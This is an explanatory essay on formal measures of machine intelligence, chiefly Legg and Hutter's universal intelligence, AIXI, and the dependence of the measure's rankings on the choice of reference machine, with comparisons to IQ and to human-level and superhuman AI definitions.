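# Measuring human-level and superhuman intelligence: formal measures and human baselines

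## What is a formal intelligence measure?

A formal intelligence measure is a mathematical rule that scores any system on how well it performs across a precisely defined range of tasks, without using human performance as the standard. The best-known example is universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed in the mid-2000s to compare systems as different as people, dogs, flies, robots and prediction algorithms on one scale. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) drew on the common features of psychologists' definitions to describe intelligence informally as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) turned this idea into an equation, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) set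 out the full argument.

### Why an IQ score does not carry over to machines

The psychologist William Stern introduced the intelligence quotient (IQ), a child's mental age divided by their real age. Multiplied by 100, this gave a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old an IQ of 120. Modern tests instead fit the results of a large group to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, a person who scores 130 did better than about 98 percent of the group.

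Legg and Hutter objected that such a score makes little sense for machines. Some machines may perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and a ranking doesn't show the size of the gap. The population of machines also keeps changing as technology advances, so a program that scored 130 against the machines of one year might score 90 against those of the next, with its code unchanged. Psychologists can assume that a person who continues number series well on an IQ test has wider abilities, but a computer could earn a respectable IQ using only special-purpose algorithms for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies, and be nearly useless at anything else.

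IQ is a norm-referenced score, which means it gives a person's position relative to a population. An absolute score depends only on how the person does on the tasks. The same test can produce both. In the article *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014), the education researcher James Popham describes a spelling test drawn from 250 hard words. A pupil who spells 90 percent of them correctly has an absolute score of 90 percent, but may be at the 98th, 78th or 30th percentile, depending on how the comparison group did. An absolute score applies only to the kind of task tested, so this pupil's score doesn't measure arithmetic. A general absolute measure needs a far wider set of tasks, and Legg and Hutter included every task that a computer could in principle run.

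Scores also differ in how much arithmetic they support. Most scientists still use the distinctions that Stevens (1946) drew in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. An ordinal scale gives only order. The encyclopedia entry *Measurement in Science* cites the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10, although the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. A ratio scale, such as length in metres or temperature in kelvin, has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful in any unit.

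Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales designed to approximate interval scales, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence. This is reasonable for people, because the differences among them are small compared with their distance from zero. Machines range down to programs that act at random, so the position of zero matters more for them. IQ is not a ratio scale, so it cannot support the claim that a machine is ten times as intelligent as a person.

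### Agent, environment and reward

Legg and Hutter treat every test as an exchange of signals between an agent, which is the system under test, and an environment, which is the task. The environment returns a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how well the agent is doing.

Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess earns both coins, worth $1, and a wrong guess earns nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is its action, the fallen coins are its observation and the money is its reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so always guessing 1 earns an average of 50 cents a round, against about 33 cents for guessing at random. If each coin instead lands heads 80 percent of the time,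 two heads come up in 64 percent of rounds, and an agent that keeps guessing 1 earns an average of only 32 cents. An agent that keeps count of the results can detect the bias and switch to guessing 2.

Legg and Hutter used rewards in place of instructions because they did not want to assume that a machine understands language. Experimenters likewise reward the behaviour they want from a rat because they cannot explain the task to it in words. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this method makes it hard to separate working out what the task is from solving it.

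In the formal version, the agent, π, is any rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. The agent may be a computer program or a person pressing keys. The environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.

When rewards are added up, the ranking of two agents can depend on how many rounds they play. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 rounds the second leads, by 936 to about 900. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, usually discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then the ranking can depend on the rate. Legg and Hutter avoided having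 to choose a rate by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the designer of each environment decides in advance how reward is spread over time. The expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, written V(π,μ), therefore lies between 0 and 1.

### Complexity and the weight of an environment

The list of computable environments is infinite, and nobody can give equal weight to every item on an infinite list and still have the weights add up to 1. Some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, and they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object:

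K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is a string of binary digits, p is a program, l(p) is its length, and U is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs.

Their example is a string of a trillion zeros. A very short program can produce it by printing a 0 a trillion times, and the number one trillion takes only about 40 binary digits to write. A trillion digits from coin tosses will almost certainly have no such shortcut, so the shortest program for them has to contain more or less the whole string. This is because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Of all the strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

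K depends on the reference machine, because an instruction that is short on one computer may be long on another. Any universal machine can run a translator for another's programs, so changing the machine increases K by at most the length of the translator, whatever the string. A thousand-bit translator is negligible beside a billion-bit program but not beside an environment that takes only ten bits to describe, so the choice of machine can change the ranking of agents.

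Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on it too. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Although 58 also fits the four numbers, an examiner marks it wrong because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to make the same kind of guess. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that bet on simple explanations will score higher on average.

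More intelligent agents will not win every time. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Each "Yes" earns the note, so by the thirteenth any sensible player has learned to say it, but the thirteenth "Yes" gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say "No" and live, even though "Yes" was the more intelligent choice given the evidence. A total score over many environments can reflect this better than the result of one game.

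The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)). Each extra bit of program length halves it, so an environment ten bits more complex than another counts about a thousandth as much. Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty, because an environment with intricate behaviour is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the effort to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because the mathematics requires only that the weights shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, and countless other sets of weights would do that. Choosing these particular weights is therefore a judgement about what an intelligent agent should expect of the world.

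### The formula and a worked example

The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

An agent π's score Υ is a weighted sum (Σ) of the total reward V(π,μ) it can expect in each computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Each environment has weight 2^(−K(μ)). The weights sum to less than 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1. No agent scores exactly 0, since some environments give reward regardless of what the agent does. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, has the highest score by definition.

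Three toy environments show how the parts combine. Each has two buttons, 0 and 1, and the available reward halves every round (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), so the total cannot exceed 1.

- In the button environment, adapted from the 2006 paper, the agent receives the payment whenever it presses 1.
- In the alternation environment, from the 2007 paper, it receives the payment whenever it presses a different button from the round before.
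- In the slide environment, also from 2007, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. Pressing 0 means resting there for a sixteenth of the round's payment. Pressing 1 means climbing, which pays nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down and receives the full payment whatever it presses.

Suppose, for illustration, that these environments have complexities of 3, 4 and 6 bits. Consider an agent that presses 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. In the button environment it collects 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 2/3. In the alternation environment it collects every reward after the first round, a total of 1/2. On the slide it climbs in odd rounds and slides in even ones, collecting 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 1/3. Its score over the three is (1/8 × 2/3) + (1/16 × 1/2) + (1/64 × 1/3), or about 0.120. The table compares it with an agent that always presses 1 and an agent that learns. The learning agent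 presses 1 first, continues if that is rewarded, and otherwise alternates.

| Environment | Assumed complexity | Weight | Alternating agent | Agent that always presses 1 | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternation | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Slide | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.120 | 0.130 | 0.161 |

The agent that always presses 1 scores higher than the alternating agent, although it earns nothing in the second environment, because the first environment has twice the weight. If the two environments were equally complex, the order would reverse. The learning agent earns the most any agent could in all three environments, and it needs only one round's evidence to do so. The scale has a true zero, so ratios between scores are arithmetically sound. An agent with twice the Υ of another has twice the expected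 weighted reward, but whether it is twice as intelligent depends on whether one accepts the weights.

### A definition that nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate the full sum, because it has infinitely many terms and requires the exact complexity of each environment, which no program can calculate in general. To prove that a program is the shortest for an environment, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter candidate, including those that have run for a long time without finishing, and no general method can determine whether such a program will ever stop. A researcher can lower the estimate of K by finding shorter programs, but usually cannot prove that no shorter one exists.

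Legg and Hutter say they offer a definition of machine intelligence, not a practical test. They defend this by comparing intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check this completely, so in practice people run a battery of statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Similarly, if a fixed set of tests defined intelligence, someone could build an unintelligent machine that met the definition. This is a good argument for having an ideal definition, but it doesn't show how close any practical score comes to that ideal.

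Legg and Hutter suggested approximating the measure by generating environments at random, running the agent in each and weighting the results. They also proposed replacing K with a computable relative such as Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that prints a trillion zeros is short but takes at least a trillion steps, so its running time adds about 40 bits. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) builds a test on Kt and explains that Kt can measure difficulty because it is the logarithm of the time a systematic search through all programs would need, at most, to find the solution. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, uses Υ only as a point of reference to give its idea of superintelligence some formal grounding, and describes this use as "not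 literal".

### Item response theory

Most working scales for people, and many for AI systems, derive the difficulty of a question from who answers it correctly. Item response theory, the statistical model behind them, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to place test-takers and items on one scale. In the common version that *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes, the probability of a correct answer follows an S-shaped logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. With a = 1, it rises to 73 percent for a test-taker one unit above the item and 88 percent at two units; with a = 3, it reaches 95 percent at one unit. Ability is inferred from the answers, and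 *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, points out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different abilities if they miss different questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar curve to whole benchmarks, so that models that never took the same tests can share a scale. The scale's zero is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Difficulties are also estimated from answers, so, as Hernández-Orallo notes, the method cannot anticipate how hard an item is when no one has yet solved it.

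## Where do humans and superhuman systems fall on the scale?

Nobody can calculate an agent's Υ, but we can sometimes argue that one agent must score higher than another. Legg and Hutter did this for six agents, from one that acts at random up to AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of the scale. They also considered humans but could not place them on the scale.

### From random actions to planning ahead

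The random agent gives every action the same probability, so it cannot exploit even the simplest regularity. Legg and Hutter rank it last among agents that are not trying to do badly.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also has a very low Υ. It can only play chess, so it earns little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Chess also takes many bits to describe, so it carries hardly any weight. If it takes 1,000 bits, its weight is 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), and perfect play can add no more than that to the score. An agent that earns 0.01 more than Deep Blue in a single ten-bit environment gains vastly more, about 0.00001.

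A very simple learner can therefore score higher than Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter's example keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best average reward so far, and otherwise it acts at random. In the button environment, which gives a reward whenever the agent presses 1, this learner collects 0.65 on average, compared with 0.5 for the random agent. This assumes that it treats an untried button as worth nothing and breaks ties at random. Its first press is right half the time, and it then earns 1/2 at once and an average of 95 percent of the remaining 1/2, for a total of 0.975. Otherwise it faces the same situation again with half the reward left. The average E therefore satisfies E = 1/2 × 0.975 + 1/2 × E/2, which gives 0.65.

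The learner does worse than the random agent in the alternation environment, collecting about 0.18 against 0.25. This environment rewards only a change of button, and the learner tends to keep pressing a button that has produced a reward. With weights of 1/8 for the button environment and 1/16 for alternation, the learner still has the higher weighted total, 0.092 against 0.078. Legg and Hutter expect it to beat the random agent in almost every environment, but a higher Υ requires only that its weighted gains exceed its weighted losses.

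The next agent keeps statistics on the last two rounds, so it can learn to alternate. Legg and Hutter rank it higher because it can adapt to every regularity that the simpler learner can, and to others. This argument omits the fact that a larger table takes longer to fill, and a slow start loses a lot of reward in an environment that gives most of it in the first rounds.

An agent that also plans ahead ranks above it. In the playground slide example, if the reward for sliding is 1 now and 1/2 on the next step, resting twice earns 1/16 + 1/32, or about 0.09, while climbing and then sliding earns nothing for the climb and 0.5 for the slide. An agent that looks only at the next reward will rest, but one that adds up the next two will climb.

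These comparisons are easy because each learner extends the one before. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that for more complex agents it is usually hard to establish in theory which has the higher Υ. Modern AI systems with different designs and training seldom extend one another this way, so the examples offer little help in ranking them.

### AIXI as the upper bound

AIXI treats every computable environment as one it might be in. It gives each a starting probability proportional to its weight, 2^(−K(μ)). After every observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others. It then considers all the ways the interaction could continue and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It explores when it expects the information to bring more reward later than it gives up by exploring.

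AIXI has the highest possible Υ because it maximises the same weighted sum that Υ measures. This is by design, since Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. But AIXI doesn't get the most reward in every environment. For example, if only two environments existed, a 3-bit one that rewards pressing 1 and a 4-bit one that rewards pressing 0, with rewards that halve each round, the best agent would press 1 first, because the simpler environment is twice as likely, and switch to 0 if it got no reward. It would collect a total of 1 in the first environment and 1/2 in the second, for a score of 1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.156. An agent that always pressed 0 would do better in the second environment but get nothing in the first, and would score about 0.063.

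An agent that knew in advance which environment it faced could score 0.188 in this example. Even the best agent loses some reward while finding out which environment it is in. The top of the scale is therefore below the sum of all the weights, and nobody can calculate its exact value.

Computable programs can approach AIXI from below. Genewein and colleagues explain that some are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily. They also explain that AIXI cannot treat itself or another AIXI as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this limitation with a class of environments that can contain other universal agents.

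### No score for people

Legg and Hutter give no figure for humans. They expect people to recognise the structure of extremely simple environments and earn the maximum reward, but they say it is hard to know how well people would do in more complex ones. Much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and an arbitrary computable environment may be unlike anything a person has seen or heard. They suggest that people may not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, and that only experiments could show whether this is true.

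A person might be far better than a modest algorithm at everything that matters in human life and still have only a slightly higher Υ, because Υ gives the most weight to the simplest environments. If both do well in those, the person's advantage has to come from environments with less weight.

Hutter took up the question again in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), asking whether people are so far below the top of the scale that more intelligent machines would be incomprehensible to them, or close enough that such machines would merely be more intelligent. He doubts that people are already near-optimal at achieving goals but says he cannot rule it out. He notes that behaviour that seemed irrational often turns out to be rational once someone identifies the right goal. But people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good reason why the progression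 should stop near humans.

This extrapolation is reasonable, but it doesn't show where people fall on Υ. The comparison with dogs and worms is based on life in the physical world, while Υ covers every computable environment. How far a system could surpass people also varies greatly between environments. In tic-tac-toe, no system can play better than an adult who never loses. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but searching every game to the end to find it is infeasible, so a program can be far better than any person and still have room to improve.

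### Human level and superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein and colleagues, June 2026, later revised) uses Υ as the background for its definitions of human-level and superhuman AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. AIXI is the endpoint of the continuum. The paper does not compute a threshold for AGI or ASI. Genewein and colleagues consider the exact boundaries less important than a significant difference in Υ between the two.

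They set a high bar for ASI. In their illustration, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would perhaps be ten times faster. The date matters because better tools make people more capable, and a group with advanced enough technology could build an ASI and let it solve the problem. AlphaGo, which is superhuman at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, do not qualify because each works in a single domain. A system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks without surpassing them would fall between AGI and ASI.

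An alternative definition, which the report calls "human obsolescence", counts a system as an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. This may be much harder to meet than the first definition, because people can use AI to extend their own abilities far into the range of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues prefer the first definition, partly because the second could wrongly suggest that people are no longer needed. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, they would still be needed to direct it towards results they find useful.

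Both definitions depend on human performance, which Υ was meant to avoid. The idea of a continuum with an upper end comes from Υ, but the definitions place AGI and ASI on it by comparing them with groups of people. Nobody has shown how to convert "better than tens of thousands of experts" into a value of Υ.

Any such conversion would also have to account for what each system has learned before it is tested. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts without data, while a large language model has already learned from an enormous body of text. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI's proper counterpart is the model's architecture together with its training algorithm, scored over the whole lifetime of learning. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialised system might beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, though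 AIXI is guaranteed to come out ahead eventually as the set of tasks grows broader. Prior learning also complicates comparisons with people, since an adult brings decades of experience to a test.

The range of tasks is also open to question. Most computable environments have no connection with anything people want to do, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that the measure could be limited to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. A softer version would keep every environment but make the relevant ones more probable. Either would make the score more useful for comparing machines with people, but the measure would then depend partly on human judgement about which tasks are of interest.

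A single position on the scale also doesn't show how uneven real systems are. With ideal algorithms, Υ would rise smoothly with computing power, but actual systems can be far above people on one task and below them on another. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. They conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start. "Human-level" in their sense therefore describes the breadth of a system's abilities more than a point where it equals a person.

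### What a gap near the top means

Even if researchers could place people and machines on the scale, they would still need to interpret the distances between them. Suppose the measure had one environment at each level of complexity, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that earns the full reward at every level up to n, and nothing beyond, would score 1 − 2^(−n). Progress from level 1 to level 2 would raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75, but progress from level 10 to level 20 would raise it by less than 0.001.

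This toy example exaggerates the effect because the full measure has many more environments at higher complexity. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) gives the total weight of complexity level h as N(h) × 2^(−h), where N(h) is the number of environments at that level. This number is limited because, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* states, no more than 2^m strings can have descriptions of m bits or fewer. The actual count depends on how the reference machine encodes its programs.

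One of Hernández-Orallo's examples is a language of four-bit characters in which one of the 16 characters marks the end of a program. It allows 1 program of 4 bits, 15 of 8 bits, 225 of 12 bits and so on. If each program is a different environment and each program length is a level, the levels have total weights of 1/16, 15/256, 225/4096 and so on, each 15/16 of the one before. An agent that solves the first n levels scores 1 − (15/16)^n.

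| Levels solved | Score with one environment per level | Score with four-bit characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.9990 | 0.476 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.725 |
| 100 | within 10^(−30) of 1 | 0.998 |

In this language, progress from level 10 to level 20 adds 0.25. The compression starts at higher levels, and progress from level 100 to level 200 adds less than 0.002.

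A more efficient encoding can flatten the curve further. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a way to specify a whole number n in about log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits, with logarithms to base 2. A program can use these bits to state the length of its main part, which can then be any string of n bits. Programs with a main part of 1,000 bits have a combined weight of about 1 in 200,000, and those with 2,000 bits about 1 in 480,000, so doubling the length reduces the weight by a factor of only 2.4. Some of these programs may describe the same environment, which lowers the true count. But in any encoding the weights add up to no more than 1, so beyond some level the remaining environments are together worth less than 0.001.

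Scores can also bunch together lower on the scale. According to *AI Evaluation* (2014), most environments hardly distinguish between agents, because every agent scores the same or gets stuck after a few steps. Rewards that every agent receives also distort the ratios between scores. If a random agent scores 0.30 and two learners score 0.35 and 0.40, the better learner's score is only 1.14 times the other's, but its lead over the random agent is twice as large.

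A different scale can separate the highest scores again. Hutter considers replacing a score I, which has a maximum of 1, with 1/(1 − I). In the toy example with one environment per level, this turns the scores for levels 10 and 20 into 1,024 and 1,048,576. Their base-2 logarithms are 10 and 20. All three scales put the agents in the same order, but the second agent's score is 0.1 percent higher on the original scale, about a thousand times as high on Hutter's and twice as high on the logarithmic one. Hernández-Orallo gets the same result as the logarithmic scale by weighting every level of difficulty equally, so that an agent that succeeds up to twice the difficulty gets twice the score. He objects that Υ gives easy problems more weight than hard ones, when most people would want the reverse or at least equal weights. However, because there are infinitely many levels, his total is finite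 only if performance falls quickly enough as difficulty rises.

Other measures have the same problem as Υ. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even if researchers agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide which numbers to assign to them. His example is the Elo rating in chess, which assumes that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Elo measures strength on a logarithmic scale, so a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo, which means exponentially in odds. Similarly, a system whose reliability rises from 99 to 99.9 percent gains less than one percentage point but makes a tenth as many mistakes. As reliability approaches 100 percent, the average time between failures goes to infinity, although the system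 is still doing the same kind of task.

Hutter finds the original bounded scale more natural for chess. On that scale, an extra 0.001 is a tiny improvement wherever it occurs, and a perfect player is 1,000 times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, rather than infinitely more. But he allows that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead on Υ might decide which of them survives or holds power. Rescaling Υ is also difficult in practice, because its maximum is AIXI's score, which nobody can compute, and small errors in that maximum have large effects. An agent that scores 0.600 is ten times closer to the top if the maximum is 0.601 than if it is 0.610.

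At any height on the scale, the agent with the higher Υ can expect more total reward under the chosen weights, but near the top the ranking may be a poor guide to performance on hard problems. In the toy model with one environment per level, an agent that solves 20 levels but loses 1 percent of the reward in the simplest environment scores about 0.995, below the 0.999 of an agent that solves only ten levels without a mistake. With four-bit characters, the same lapse lowers the score by 0.0006, and the more capable agent stays far ahead.

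The size of a gap in Υ is even harder to interpret, because a difference of 0.001 could reflect a small lapse in an easy environment or mastery of many harder ones. The significant difference that Genewein and colleagues expect between AGI and ASI could therefore be numerically very small.

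## Is the ranking objective?

Legg and Hutter describe universal intelligence as objective because no human judge influences the score, but they acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, with a suitable reference machine, even an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score.

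### How a constant can reverse a ranking

The invariance constant is the length of the translator that lets one machine run another's programs. Changing the reference machine can raise any complexity by at most this length. Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines.

Even a small constant matters, because each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose a person, H, and an AI system, M, take a test with two environments. H scores 0.9 in environment A and 0.3 in B, while M scores 0.4 and 0.8. On one reference machine, A has a complexity of 2 bits and B of 4, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. On another, the complexities are swapped.

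| | Score in A | Score in B | Total if A is simpler | Total if B is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.244 | 0.131 |
| M | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.150 | 0.225 |

H leads on the first reference machine and M on the second, although both behave as before. Each beats the other by 0.5 in one environment, so the one that wins in the simpler environment ranks higher. This can happen with ordinary reference machines. If A involves following a moving shape and B involves multiplying long numbers, a machine with a built-in multiplication instruction may need a shorter program for B than for A, while one with built-in graphics may need a shorter program for A.

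The constant guarantees that the leader stays ahead only when its score is many times the other's. If the translators take c bits in one direction and d bits in the other, the ratio must be more than 2^(c+d). With two-bit translators, that threshold is 16, and H's score is only 1.6 times the other's. With ten-bit translators, the threshold is about a million.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows that the constant can also be huge in one direction and tiny in the other. An ordinary universal machine will almost certainly need a program of about a million bits to print the record of a million coin tosses. A second machine could print that record when its program is the single digit 0, and otherwise drop an initial 1 and run the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is still universal, and every ordinary program is only one bit longer on it, but the complexity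 of the record falls from about a million bits to one.

This matters little in much of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which deals with very long strings. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. The ranking of H and M, however, depends on which universal machine is used.

### Leike and Hutter's theorem

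In sequence prediction, a bad choice of machine does limited damage. A predictor that starts with poor assumptions corrects them as it sees more data, and the number of extra mistakes it makes is bounded by a constant. But an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its starting assumptions lead it to avoid an action, it may never find out that they were wrong.

Leike and Hutter used the choice of reference machine to make AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Υ, behave badly. They start with any computable policy, such as "always do nothing", and construct an environment that behaves exactly like the usual mixture of all computable environments as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the environment gives zero reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that makes this environment very probable from the start.

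Suppose AIXI's prior makes the trap 100 times as likely as the usual mixture. While AIXI follows the policy, the trap and the mixture predict the same observations, so experience doesn't change these odds. The probability of the trap stays at about 99 percent, and any departure from the policy has an expected reward of less than 0.01. AIXI will therefore keep to the policy as long as the policy's expected reward is above 0.01. If the policy predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will too, and will get fewer right than it would by guessing at random.

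The same method can distort the measure. Leike and Hutter use a version of Υ with discounted rewards, in which scores still lie between 0 and 1. For an AIXI built for an ordinary reference machine, they construct an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. On a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight, that AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. A suitable choice of reference machine can also bring any computable agent's score as close to the maximum as desired. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective".

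They also constructed a reference machine on which all agents tie, provided the agents care only about a fixed number of rounds. Each program on this machine begins with a string of digits that scrambles the agent's actions. Every possible string occurs equally often, so no sequence of actions does better than another.

A ranking of two agents could hold under every choice of weights only if one agent did at least as well as the other in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment leads both to the point where their actions first differ, then rewards one forever and gives the other nothing. Another environment does the reverse. So if a person and an AI system ever act differently while there is still reward to gain, the person ranks higher under some reference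 machine and the AI system ranks higher under another.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem shows that bad reference machines exist, but not that anyone would naturally choose one, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. For any fixed reference machine, Υ is a definite quantity and AIXI still has the highest score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore treats intelligence as relative to a stated set of weights. On this view, a score is incomplete unless its reference machine is stated.

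AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, even when it never tries a better one. In a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, the trap does not prevent an agent of AIXI's type from approaching the best possible performance, provided that the agent looks further and further ahead.

BayesExp, an agent that adds deliberate exploration, approaches optimal time-averaged performance in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the optimality criterion by falling into a trap where the best possible policy is simple and earns almost no reward. Leike and Hutter doubt that this criterion is a good standard for an intelligent agent.

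### Can anyone identify a natural machine?

Legg and Hutter first responded to the problem by proposing to allow only very simple reference machines, for example by limiting the number of internal states and symbols. This would rule out Müller's machine with a million coin tosses built in. But a two-bit shift in the complexities reverses the ranking of H and M, and two equally simple machines could easily differ by that much.

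Leike and Hutter consider another filter, which requires short translators in both directions between a candidate and some accepted machine. They object that someone still has to choose the accepted machine. Judging by their own figures, the filter also doesn't rule out a disastrous machine. The machine that makes the trap 100 times as likely as everything else needs at most 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but it can still be short because "always do nothing" has a short description.

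Müller tried to settle the question by looking at how easily machines imitate one another. An unnatural machine should be hard for other machines to imitate, because doing so takes a long program. He studied a random walk in which each universal machine reads random digits and turns into whichever machine those digits make it imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was. He proved that it never settles, because there are endless series of machines in which each almost always turns into the next, a slightly modified copy, and the walk can continue along such a series forever.

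Some restricted sets of machines give a stable pattern, but then the choice of set matters. Müller argues that every attempt of this kind will leave some ambiguity, because one can always swap the names of the objects that the programs describe. In the example of H and M, swapping the names of A and B reverses the ranking.

Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the choice of machine either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that any such average is equivalent to using a single universal machine, so choosing the weights in effect chooses that machine. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes an approach by Peter Sunehag and Hutter that improves a starting machine by making useful programs short. This still requires choosing the starting machine and judging which programs are useful.

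*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a more modest option, in which everyone agrees by convention on one minimal machine, keeping the hidden constants small. Agreement would make scores reproducible, but it would show only that H ranks higher than M on that machine, not that H is more intelligent.

### Are highly capable agents less sensitive?

Legg and Hutter also expected that switching from one simple reference machine to another would have only a minor effect for highly intelligent machines that can cope with many environments. This is partly reasonable, because an agent that earns at least 95 percent of the available reward in every environment of a test will total at least 95 percent under any choice of weights. But the weights can still change how two such agents rank. If one earns 96 percent in environment A and 99 percent in environment B, and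 the other earns the reverse, their ranking depends on which environment has more weight.

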